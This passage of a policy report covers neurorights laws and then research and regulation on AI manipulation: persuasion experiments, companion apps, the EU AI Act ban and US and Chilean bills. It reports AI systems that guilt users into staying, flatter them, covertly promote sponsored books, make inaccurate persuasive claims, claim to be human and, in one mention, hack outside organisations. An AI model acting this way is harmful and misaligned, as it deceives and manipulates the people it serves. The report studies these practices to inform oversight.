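There is also some support for deterrence. Bloomberg Law's *Brain Data Companies Brace for Patchwork of Privacy Regulations* reports that some companies are preparing to comply and have adopted self-governance principles. But the companies most willing to talk about compliance are probably the more careful ones, and the two surveys of policies do not show a wider improvement.

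An **unusable law** would also produce no cases. The doubts about coverage make this a serious possibility in Montana and Colorado.

On this evidence, undetected harm and the law's unusable wording explain the small number of cases more than deterrence does. A regulator could test this cheaply by asking ten headset companies what they have done with their customers' recordings. If their answers matched their privacy policies and those policies met the law, deterrence would be a much more plausible explanation.

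### Evidence of costs

Critics predicted that neurorights laws would hold back research and treatment. Cornejo-Plaza reports that Rommelfanger, Pustilnik and Salles argued in 2022 that protective legislation in Chile had already damaged medical care and mental health research. She answers that the patients' rights law of 2012 caused the damage. In her review of the literature, she found no harm from the constitutional reform.

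Her explanation fits the dates, since the restriction on research was nine years older than the clause. But her article is a narrative review, which summarises what other scholars have argued, and it does not count trials that started, stopped or moved abroad. It is therefore stronger evidence that critics blamed the wrong law than that the older restriction did no harm to research. The neurotechnology bill, which contains the rules that clinicians feared most, cannot have directly caused this kind of harm because it is not in force.

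The neuroethicist Joseph Fins, whom Cornejo-Plaza also quotes, feared that vague rights would lead to lawsuits that hold back scientific progress. Girardi v. Emotiv was the kind of lawsuit he feared, in that the judges had to improvise a standard. Emotiv went through a long defence, but the order did not suspend sales or stop the company's research on other customers' recordings.

In the United States, the clearest cost is legal work. Law360's *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (2025) calls a multistate compliance strategy a "gating item" for manufacturers and software developers, something they must settle before they can go ahead. The state definitions differ enough to make this claim credible, though lawyers who sell such strategies have a reason to stress the need for them. The expense would be harder for a small company to bear than for Meta.

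The laws have not visibly stopped new products. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that NextSense launched earbuds with EEG sensors in February 2026, when three of the four state laws were already in force, and that Meta was extending the uses of its wristband, which reads electrical signals from the muscles. These examples make it unlikely that the laws have crippled the industry as a whole, though companies may have abandoned or never begun other products because of them.

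### Setting the agenda

A law that protects few people directly may still be worth passing if it leads other legislatures to act. This benefit is separate from direct protection, and the test for it is what those legislatures then enact.

Chile's reform drew attention abroad. Legislators in Mexico and Brazil proposed similar amendments, and one Brazilian state adopted its own. Cornejo-Plaza adds that in 2022 the Regulatory Horizons Council, a British advisory body, recommended a medical model for consumer neurotechnology that resembles Chile's. But the resemblance is weak evidence that Chile influenced the council, because regulating brain devices like medical devices is a fairly obvious idea.

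The US laws matter more here because they impose duties on companies. The Neurorights Foundation says Connecticut's legislators aligned their law with California's without its involvement, and it presents this as proof that its work in California is shaping laws elsewhere. The Foundation is a campaign group judging its own success, but its claim is plausible for those two states.

It is harder to show that Chile influenced California. Yuste and the Foundation worked with Chile's Senate and later promoted the laws in California, Colorado and Montana. Their persistent campaigning may therefore have done more to spread the laws than Chile's example did, and the states might have acted even if Chile had not. The states also did not copy Chile's method, and Fins had urged other countries not to adopt the Chilean reforms, which he called vague and premature.

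Within Chile, the clause still requires Congress to pass a statute putting it into effect, which Congress has not done. But the clause may also have reduced the pressure to pass one, because Chile's politicians had already received credit for a world first in 2021. The delay has other likely causes.

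## What AI systems can do to people's choices without brain data

A chatbot can change what people believe, buy and sign using only words on a screen. Researchers have tested five means of influence:

- Generated argument: the system makes a case for a position and answers objections as they come.
- Personalisation: it fits the case to facts about the person.
- Emotional attachment: it behaves like a friend or partner.
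- Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy: it agrees with users and praises them.
- Design that prolongs use: for example, it replies to a goodbye in a way that makes leaving harder.

Legal definitions of neural data do not cover any of these practices, so a legislator who wants to restrict them needs a test that separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

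*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits a weakness in how a person makes decisions. Manipulation can cost people money, but the paper treats the damage to their autonomy as the deeper harm. On this view, someone manipulated into buying a book they enjoy has still been wronged.

Their companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh, while coercion removes options. Its examples include advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and psychological profiling of voters. Neither uses brain data, which fits the criticism of brain-centred rights that Susser later made with Cabrera.

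The main difficulty is borderline cases. A companion chatbot that tells a departing user "I exist solely for you" plays on guilt, but openly. A political chatbot may list thirty accurate facts for one side faster than anyone could check them. Each fact is a reason, but the number of them may overwhelm the person's judgement. A chatbot may flatter its users because people rated flattering answers highly during training, even though nobody intended to exploit anyone.

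A legislator could treat either element as sufficient, which would cover the companion but arguably also a charity that shows donors a photograph of a hungry child. Requiring both elements would exclude the charity, but also the companion.

### Political argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI-generated arguments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. On average, the AI versions moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

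Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, which made them 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the person's moral values did worse than those given the plain instruction. Extra software that picked the most persuasive of several draft replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so rules that bind only the largest AI companies would miss some persuasive models.

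The most persuasive settings also tended to be the least accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to persuade with information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The models moved opinion by about 13 points. Fifty-six debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition, moved it by about 8 points, even with paid preparation and cash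 prizes.

Coaching the debaters did not remove the AI's advantage. The AI lost it only when the researchers made its replies as short and slow as a debater's, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

This result is hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on factual claims, but the participants could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. A 13-point shift may therefore reflect both people who learned something and people who were misled, and the opinion scale cannot distinguish between them.

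When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

In the last of the four experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

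*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could lead people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The 14,779 British participants talked to models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To count as signing, a person had to visit another website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral one.

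The AI changed opinions most, and won the fewest signatures, when it was instructed to use facts. Its effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so much of what it did was get sympathisers to act. That is less troubling than overriding someone's convictions, but it could still matter a great deal in an election that depends on turnout.

### Personalisation

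In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 percent of the time.

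The article originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with the facts than without them. This result came from a calculation error, which the researchers fixed in an *Author Correction* in September 2026. The corrected estimate is still large, at 49 percent higher odds of agreement, but it is so uncertain that personalisation could have had no effect or could have more than doubled the odds. The study therefore does not establish that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive.

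In the far larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. This is good evidence against the fear that a short personal profile makes an AI irresistible. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that has read a user's private messages for a year, because the models in these studies had only survey answers.

### Steering a purchase

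The shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to hidden influence in Susser's sense. It asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book through a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Detection accuracy in the table is the average share of correct answers when participants named the promoted books, counting anyone who noticed no promotion as zero.

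| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranks them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

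Replacing search with a chatbot made no reliable difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade did make a difference, and the shop could look the same whether or not the chatbot was following that instruction. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but it still worked better than placement alone.

With the labels, the rate fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a drop too small to be statistically significant. This is the most awkward result for lawmakers, because disclosure is an obvious remedy for hidden influence. Labeling messages as coming from an AI may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

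It is less clear that the shoppers were harmed. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else when offered a dollar in its place. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. But the sponsored books were a random selection, so they were no worse on average than the others. A real shop could promote whatever earns it the most, even if it suits the customer badly.

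### Goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate the user and collected 200 replies from each app.

In five of the apps, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4 percent of its replies. In some, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon or hurting it. In others, it hinted at something still to come, and in a few it described grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this, so companies can avoid it. We can't tell from the audit whether the other companies intended the behaviour. Character.ai hosts characters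 that users create, and a model imitating human conversation might produce a clingy reply without being instructed to.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and sent it a farewell. People who got a neutral reply sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed another 16 seconds, while those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 and stayed another 98 seconds. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement evidently refers to messages. The extra time was less than a minute and a half in a single session, so it isn't evidence of a lasting habit.

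Curiosity explained why people stayed after the teaser, and anger led people to answer the more forceful replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants said again that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, people shown the teaser rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. An authority that relies on complaints would probably learn of the crude tactics but miss the most effective one.

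### Attachment and flattery

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied longer use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B so that it acted more or less as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They assigned 2,028 British adults one version each to talk to every weekday for four weeks, while a comparison group of 1,506 had a single conversation.

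The warmer versions' lead on a 100-point scale of how engaging people found them fell from 11 points to 4. But people felt more attached to them. Sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, and the gap widened over the month. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health. People came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in some addictions. The evidence for dependence is modest, because much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

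Other studies found benefits from AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes research in which companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than those who did not. In another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. Given these mixed results, attachment alone is a weak reason to restrict a product. The case against using attachment to sell things or to stop someone leaving is stronger.

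Flattery can affect a user's relationships with other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on accounts of quarrels in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

In a second test, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep the flattery. The study measured intentions, so it is unknown whether anyone failed to apologise.

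### A developer's own test for manipulation

Most of these experiments measure influence of any kind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure manipulation specifically. They tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They distinguish process harm, an attempt to get around someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, a resulting change in belief or behaviour that is bad for the person.

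Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group talked to a model instructed to promote a particular choice through manipulation. A second talked to a model instructed to promote a choice without deceiving them, and a third read one-sided information cards. In the policy conversations, an automated judge checked the models' replies for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of the first model's replies and 8.8 percent of the second's, although nobody had asked the second model to use them.

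More manipulation did not reliably lead to more influence, and the first model was often no more effective than the second. Participants tended to change their beliefs less when a model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it cast doubt on their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting.

The results also varied by subject and country. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the second model was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results from India mostly differed from those in the other two countries. A regulator could not safely approve a model for financial advice in India based on a test about British politics.

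The experiment could not show serious harm because causing it would be unethical. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants risked only small bonuses. Counting manipulative techniques would also miss a model that misleads people by confidently making many inaccurate claims.

### From paid volunteers to the public

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to take part, whereas ordinary users can leave the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to get people into long political conversations outside a paid survey, and that the number of people reached can matter more for mass influence than the effect on each person. Rival campaigns could also use similar chatbots and partly cancel out each other's effects. But people may talk to the same chatbot every day, and the persuasion experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain an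 effect that fades after one.

Company records can give a better idea of scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports an automated analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. About one in 2,100 conversations (0.048 percent) showed signs of having distorted the user's view of reality, and 0.018 percent showed signs of having distorted the user's actions. These rates are low, but at the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 daily that showed signs of distorting the user's view of reality. The rates don't measure how many people were harmed, because a transcript rarely shows what someone believed beforehand or did afterwards.

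### What an inspector could observe

An authority could repeat several of these tests without a company's cooperation. To test other features, it would need to see inside the system or read its conversation logs.

| Feature | From outside | With access to the system or logs |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to goodbyes | Send scripted farewells and classify the replies | Whether the company designed them and how much time they gain |
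| Flattery | Submit quarrels that people have already judged | Whether training rewarded agreement |
| False claims | Collect answers and check the facts | Which false claims real users received |
| Promotion of a sponsor | Repeat the same request and look for a pattern | The chatbot's instructions and the sponsor's payments |
| Personalisation | Compare accounts with different profiles | What the system knew about a real user |
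| Targeting of vulnerable people | Pose as a vulnerable user | Whether the system identified such users and treated them differently |
| Effect on beliefs and behaviour | Run an experiment with volunteers | The company's own trials and users' later behaviour |

Outside tests work best for companion apps and flattery, because the troubling behaviour is in the replies themselves. They are less useful for hidden selling, because an inspector who sees a chatbot recommend one book repeatedly cannot tell whether a sponsor paid for the recommendations. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing such systems is difficult without knowing their objectives, constraints and logs. The sponsor's instructions may be only a few lines long, so a duty to keep them and show them to an authority would be a small burden on a company.

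Chat logs are more sensitive, and can reveal more about someone's mind than a consumer EEG recording. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations contained markers of severe vulnerability, which a company could use to protect those users or sell to them. Giving inspectors free access to logs would therefore create a new threat to mental privacy. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations, because the rest often contain personal data and could be used to train more persuasive models. An authority could reduce the risk by having the company run an agreed analysis on its own servers and report only the totals, provided someone independent checks the method.

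## Writing and enforcing bans on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act contains a general ban on manipulative AI that does not depend on the use of brain data or any other kind of data. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, although authorities could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Some US states have passed narrower laws on companion chatbots, and families and state attorneys general have sued chatbot companies under older laws. Chile's AI bill follows the European model and is still before the Senate.

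### The elements of the European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits harmful manipulation of anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting certain vulnerable people. Both bind the company that puts an AI system on the market and the company that uses it. An authority has to establish every element in the table and a plausible causal link between them.

| Element | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
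|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Any use of the person's vulnerability |
| Person affected | Anyone | Someone vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Purpose or effect | Either is enough | Either is enough |
| Distorted behaviour | Material distortion | Material distortion |
| Impaired decision | The person is appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and makes one they would not otherwise have made | Not a separate element |
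| Significant harm | Caused or reasonably likely, to that person, someone else or a group | Caused or reasonably likely, to that person or someone else |

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these elements. They do not bind the courts, but the authorities that enforce the ban will probably start from them.

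A subliminal technique works outside conscious awareness, so the ban can cover subliminal advertising, which was hard to cover with rules built around brain devices. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. A manipulative technique is designed to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, usually by exploiting a bias or a psychological weakness.

Under the Commission's reading, a person may know about the influence and still be unable to resist it. This reading is wider than the definition by Susser and colleagues, which requires the influence to be hidden. A companion chatbot that openly makes a user feel guilty for leaving could count as using a manipulative technique.

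The resulting distortion of behaviour has to be substantial. Borrowing from consumer law, the Commission lets an authority assess whether the technique could change an average person's decision, without having to prove that it did. If the system tailors its manipulation to one individual, the authority can consider that individual instead. Article 5(1)(b) does not require proof of an impaired decision, because the Commission assumes that children and other vulnerable people are already less able to protect themselves.

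The short list of vulnerabilities includes a specific social or economic situation. Extreme poverty counts as one, and debt, temporary unemployment or migration status may too. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. An authority that wanted to act against an app for exploiting lonely adults would have to use Article 5(1)(a) and also prove a manipulative technique.

### Significant harm

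The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The European Commission gives the examples of a chatbot that encourages suicide, and a companion app whose emotional cues make users so dependent that they may harm themselves or others.

The requirement of significant harm excludes much of the manipulation that researchers have measured. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot secretly promoted sponsored books. A shop that did the same might be using a manipulative technique, but choosing the wrong book is not a significant harm. An authority probably could not add up many customers' small losses either, because the Commission wants the effect on each individual to be significant.

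EU consumer law fills part of this gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm. But it covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not apply to a chatbot that manipulates voters.

Legislators later wrote an AI ban that does not require proof that anyone changed their behaviour or suffered a particular injury. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector can check this by prompting the system for an image.

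The guidelines also cover neurotechnology, but only in one example. A game company sells headgear that detects brain activity, and secretly trains players' brains so that its software can infer bank details or intimate information from the neural data. The Commission would treat this as prohibited manipulation if it is likely to cause significant harm. It does not object to brain-computer interfaces in general.

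### Manipulation that nobody intended

The Commission interprets the ban as applying even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the phrase "purposefully manipulative" suggests otherwise. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reaches the same conclusion. On this reading, a company could be responsible for a chatbot that learned during training to flatter, if the ban's other conditions were met.

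The Commission limits the ban so that it does not apply if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions. A chatbot that invents facts by accident may also fall outside it, especially if the company has warned users about its limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

A company could challenge the wider reading in court. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the AI Act's highest fines, and a narrow reading of "purposefully" would favour a company whose model learned manipulative techniques in training. The authority could answer that Article 5 expressly covers effects as well as objectives. That would not settle the matter, because those words describe the distortion of behaviour, while "purposefully" describes the technique.

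### Persuasion that remains lawful

The European Commission separates manipulation from lawful persuasion by asking several questions:

- Does the person know that someone is trying to influence them, and how?
- Is the information relevant and accurate?
- Can the person evaluate it and choose freely?
- Where consent matters, did they give it?
- Does the influence benefit both sides, or only the one exerting it?

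Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, and advertising is not manipulative in itself. For example, a shop may openly recommend products based on a customer's preferences. It manipulates the customer if it secretly infers their emotions and offers more expensive products when the customer is most likely to buy. Even subliminal techniques can be acceptable, as in a language course whose students know about and have agreed to them.

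Openness and accuracy are useful tests because an inspector can check both. The test of mutual benefit is weaker because sellers of ordinary products want a sale whether or not the buyer gains much, and nobody thinks that makes their advertising unlawful. The Commission also counts compliance with other laws in a company's favour, which helps little when those laws do not cover the technique.

Political argument is hard to classify. A chatbot that campaigns openly for a candidate passes the test of openness but may fail that of accuracy. Inaccuracy was a weakness of the most persuasive models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The provider could call the errors incidental, although that defence is weaker in an election. The authority would still have to show significant harm, and a voter who was persuaded to support another party has suffered no obvious harm. The Commission mentions wider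 harm to society, but mainly as something that can make harm to individuals worse.

The Commission would allow a companion app that uses human-like design to appeal to users and keep them engaged, as long as it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. It might prohibit an app that uses similar cues and makes people dependent. The two apps could look the same at launch, so a provider has to predict how users will react over months.

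### Enforcement since August 2026

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky explains, the lower of the two figures is the limit. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) divides enforcement among three bodies:

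- The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.
- National authorities supervise other systems, such as a companion app that runs on another company's model.
- The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that EU institutions use.

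The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This access is especially important for hidden selling, which outside tests can rarely prove.

In June 2026, the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu found that only nine of the 27 member states had clearly designated their national authorities. Twelve had done so in part, and the position in the other six was unclear. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark still had not named its supervisor when enforcement began, so Danes had no national office to complain to.

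As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have issued a decision under either manipulation ban. The European Commission's May review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), records that member states had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans work. The first reported test of the AI Act's enforcement instead concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

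Four months is short for a case of this kind, and the first cases may take years. In October the AI Office's procedural rules were still a draft. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that the office would have five years to impose a fine and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The draft gives slow investigations more time but does nothing to speed them up.

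Another law, the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, may put pressure on ChatGPT sooner. On 31 August, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of services subject to greater scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Under the Act, the largest services must assess and reduce the systemic risks that their design creates. An authority can enforce that duty without proving that the service manipulated a particular person.

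### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

American legislators have mostly avoided defining manipulation. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026, and both require companies to take specific precautions.

New York requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general enforces the law.

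California requires a notice when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators must also publish and follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images, and every three hours it must remind the user that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

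SB 243 also contains a private right of action, so someone injured by a violation can ask a court to stop it and claim damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that users therefore do not have to wait for a regulator. Mills also includes Connecticut's SB 5 among the laws narrowing what companion platforms can do.

A missing notice or crisis protocol is much easier to prove than a distorted decision. But neither California's nor New York's law, as first enacted, prohibits the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. An operator could display every required notice, refer suicidal users to a helpline and still let its chatbot plead with people who try to leave.

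Disclosure can also fail in practice. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips reports asking chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. One on Character.AI answered "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, said it was "quite human". Phillips teaches law in England, so these answers do not show a breach of American or EU law, and few people would believe they were talking to Oscar Wilde. Regulators will still have to decide whether a notice elsewhere on the screen is enough when the chatbot denies being a machine.

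### European proposals for children and consumers

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a stricter rule for minors. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act would require companies to prevent AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

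*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the other duties. Companies would have to assess risks before launch and, unless they are very small, keep monitoring them afterwards. A social network or game could not switch on a companion automatically or encourage minors to use it. By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.

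An authority could act before significant harm occurs and without proving that a child made a bad decision. It would still have to distinguish dependency from ordinary attachment, which Roeingh considers the hardest part. A lonely teenager who finds comfort in a chatbot may be benefiting from it, and the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. Under the rule on memory, a chatbot that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts overnight may also miss a warning the next day. The safety exception addresses this, but the company would have to decide which memories to keep for safety.

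The Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act, which covers consumers of all ages, on 11 November. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would also add nearly twenty specific obligations. One target is dark patterns, such as false claims that a product has almost sold out. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that fines in cross-border cases could reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

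The proposal also addresses addictive features, personalised prices and AI agents that act on people's behalf. The Commission, which made the proposal, estimates that it could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the plan relies too much on users to protect themselves. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but doubt that its scope is clear, and want more scrutiny of how well it would protect people who use AI agents.

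Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can still change both, and in mid-November neither institution had taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act.

### Chile's AI bill

Chile's AI bill would protect people from influence that the neurotechnology bill does not cover. President Gabriel Boric's government introduced the AI bill, and the Chamber of Deputies merged it with a proposal from legislators and sent it to the Senate. Like the AI Act, the bill would sort AI systems by risk and ban those in the highest category.

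CADE Project's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* describes the ban as covering subliminal techniques that induce harmful behaviour or undermine decision-making, except in therapy to which the patient explicitly consents. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* describes a broader ban on manipulating behaviour in ways that cause harm. The difference matters because most of what a chatbot does is not subliminal. If the final text covers only subliminal techniques, the ban would not apply to a companion chatbot that openly exploits a user's guilt.

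Fines under the bill could reach 20,000 monthly tax units (about 1.5 million US dollars), as under Chile's new data protection law. The bill as reported does not tie the fine to turnover, so a penalty that is serious for a local company would be a minor expense for the largest AI developers.

Sources differ on who would impose the fines. CADE Project reports that the deputies dropped a plan for a dedicated enforcement authority, while CNN Chile says the bill would create an institution to supervise compliance, impose fines and audit high-risk systems. An existing body might receive these powers, which would partly reconcile the accounts.

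CNN Chile also reports that the bill would apply to Chilean companies and to foreign ones domiciled in Chile. If that summary is complete, the bill would leave a large gap. Emotiv had no office in Chile when Girardi sued it, and many companies that offer chatbots to Chileans online may not have one either.

The Senate's Future Challenges committee, which drafted the brain-activity clause in 2021, unanimously approved the AI bill in principle in November 2026. It had waited for a substitute text the government had announced, but voted when the text did not arrive. The bill can now go to the full Senate. The committee set 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments and expected the science ministry to present its version by then. It is not yet clear whether the ministry did so.

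A separate bill on deepfakes is in progress. The deputies approved it in general in July by 128 votes, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). It recognises a "right to digital integrity", so Chilean legislators are again naming a new right in response to a new technology.

### Lawsuits under older laws

People harmed by chatbots have brought cases without waiting for AI laws. Most of these cases contain serious allegations but few findings, and the table lists the two separately.

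| Case | Allegation | Finding by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful-death suits against companion platforms | Chatbots contributed to users' deaths | None on liability; companies settled five cases |
| Complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission | Deceptive and psychologically harmful practices | None reported |
| Italian data protection case against Replika | Unlawful use of personal data and inadequate age checks | The authority found violations and imposed a €5 million fine |
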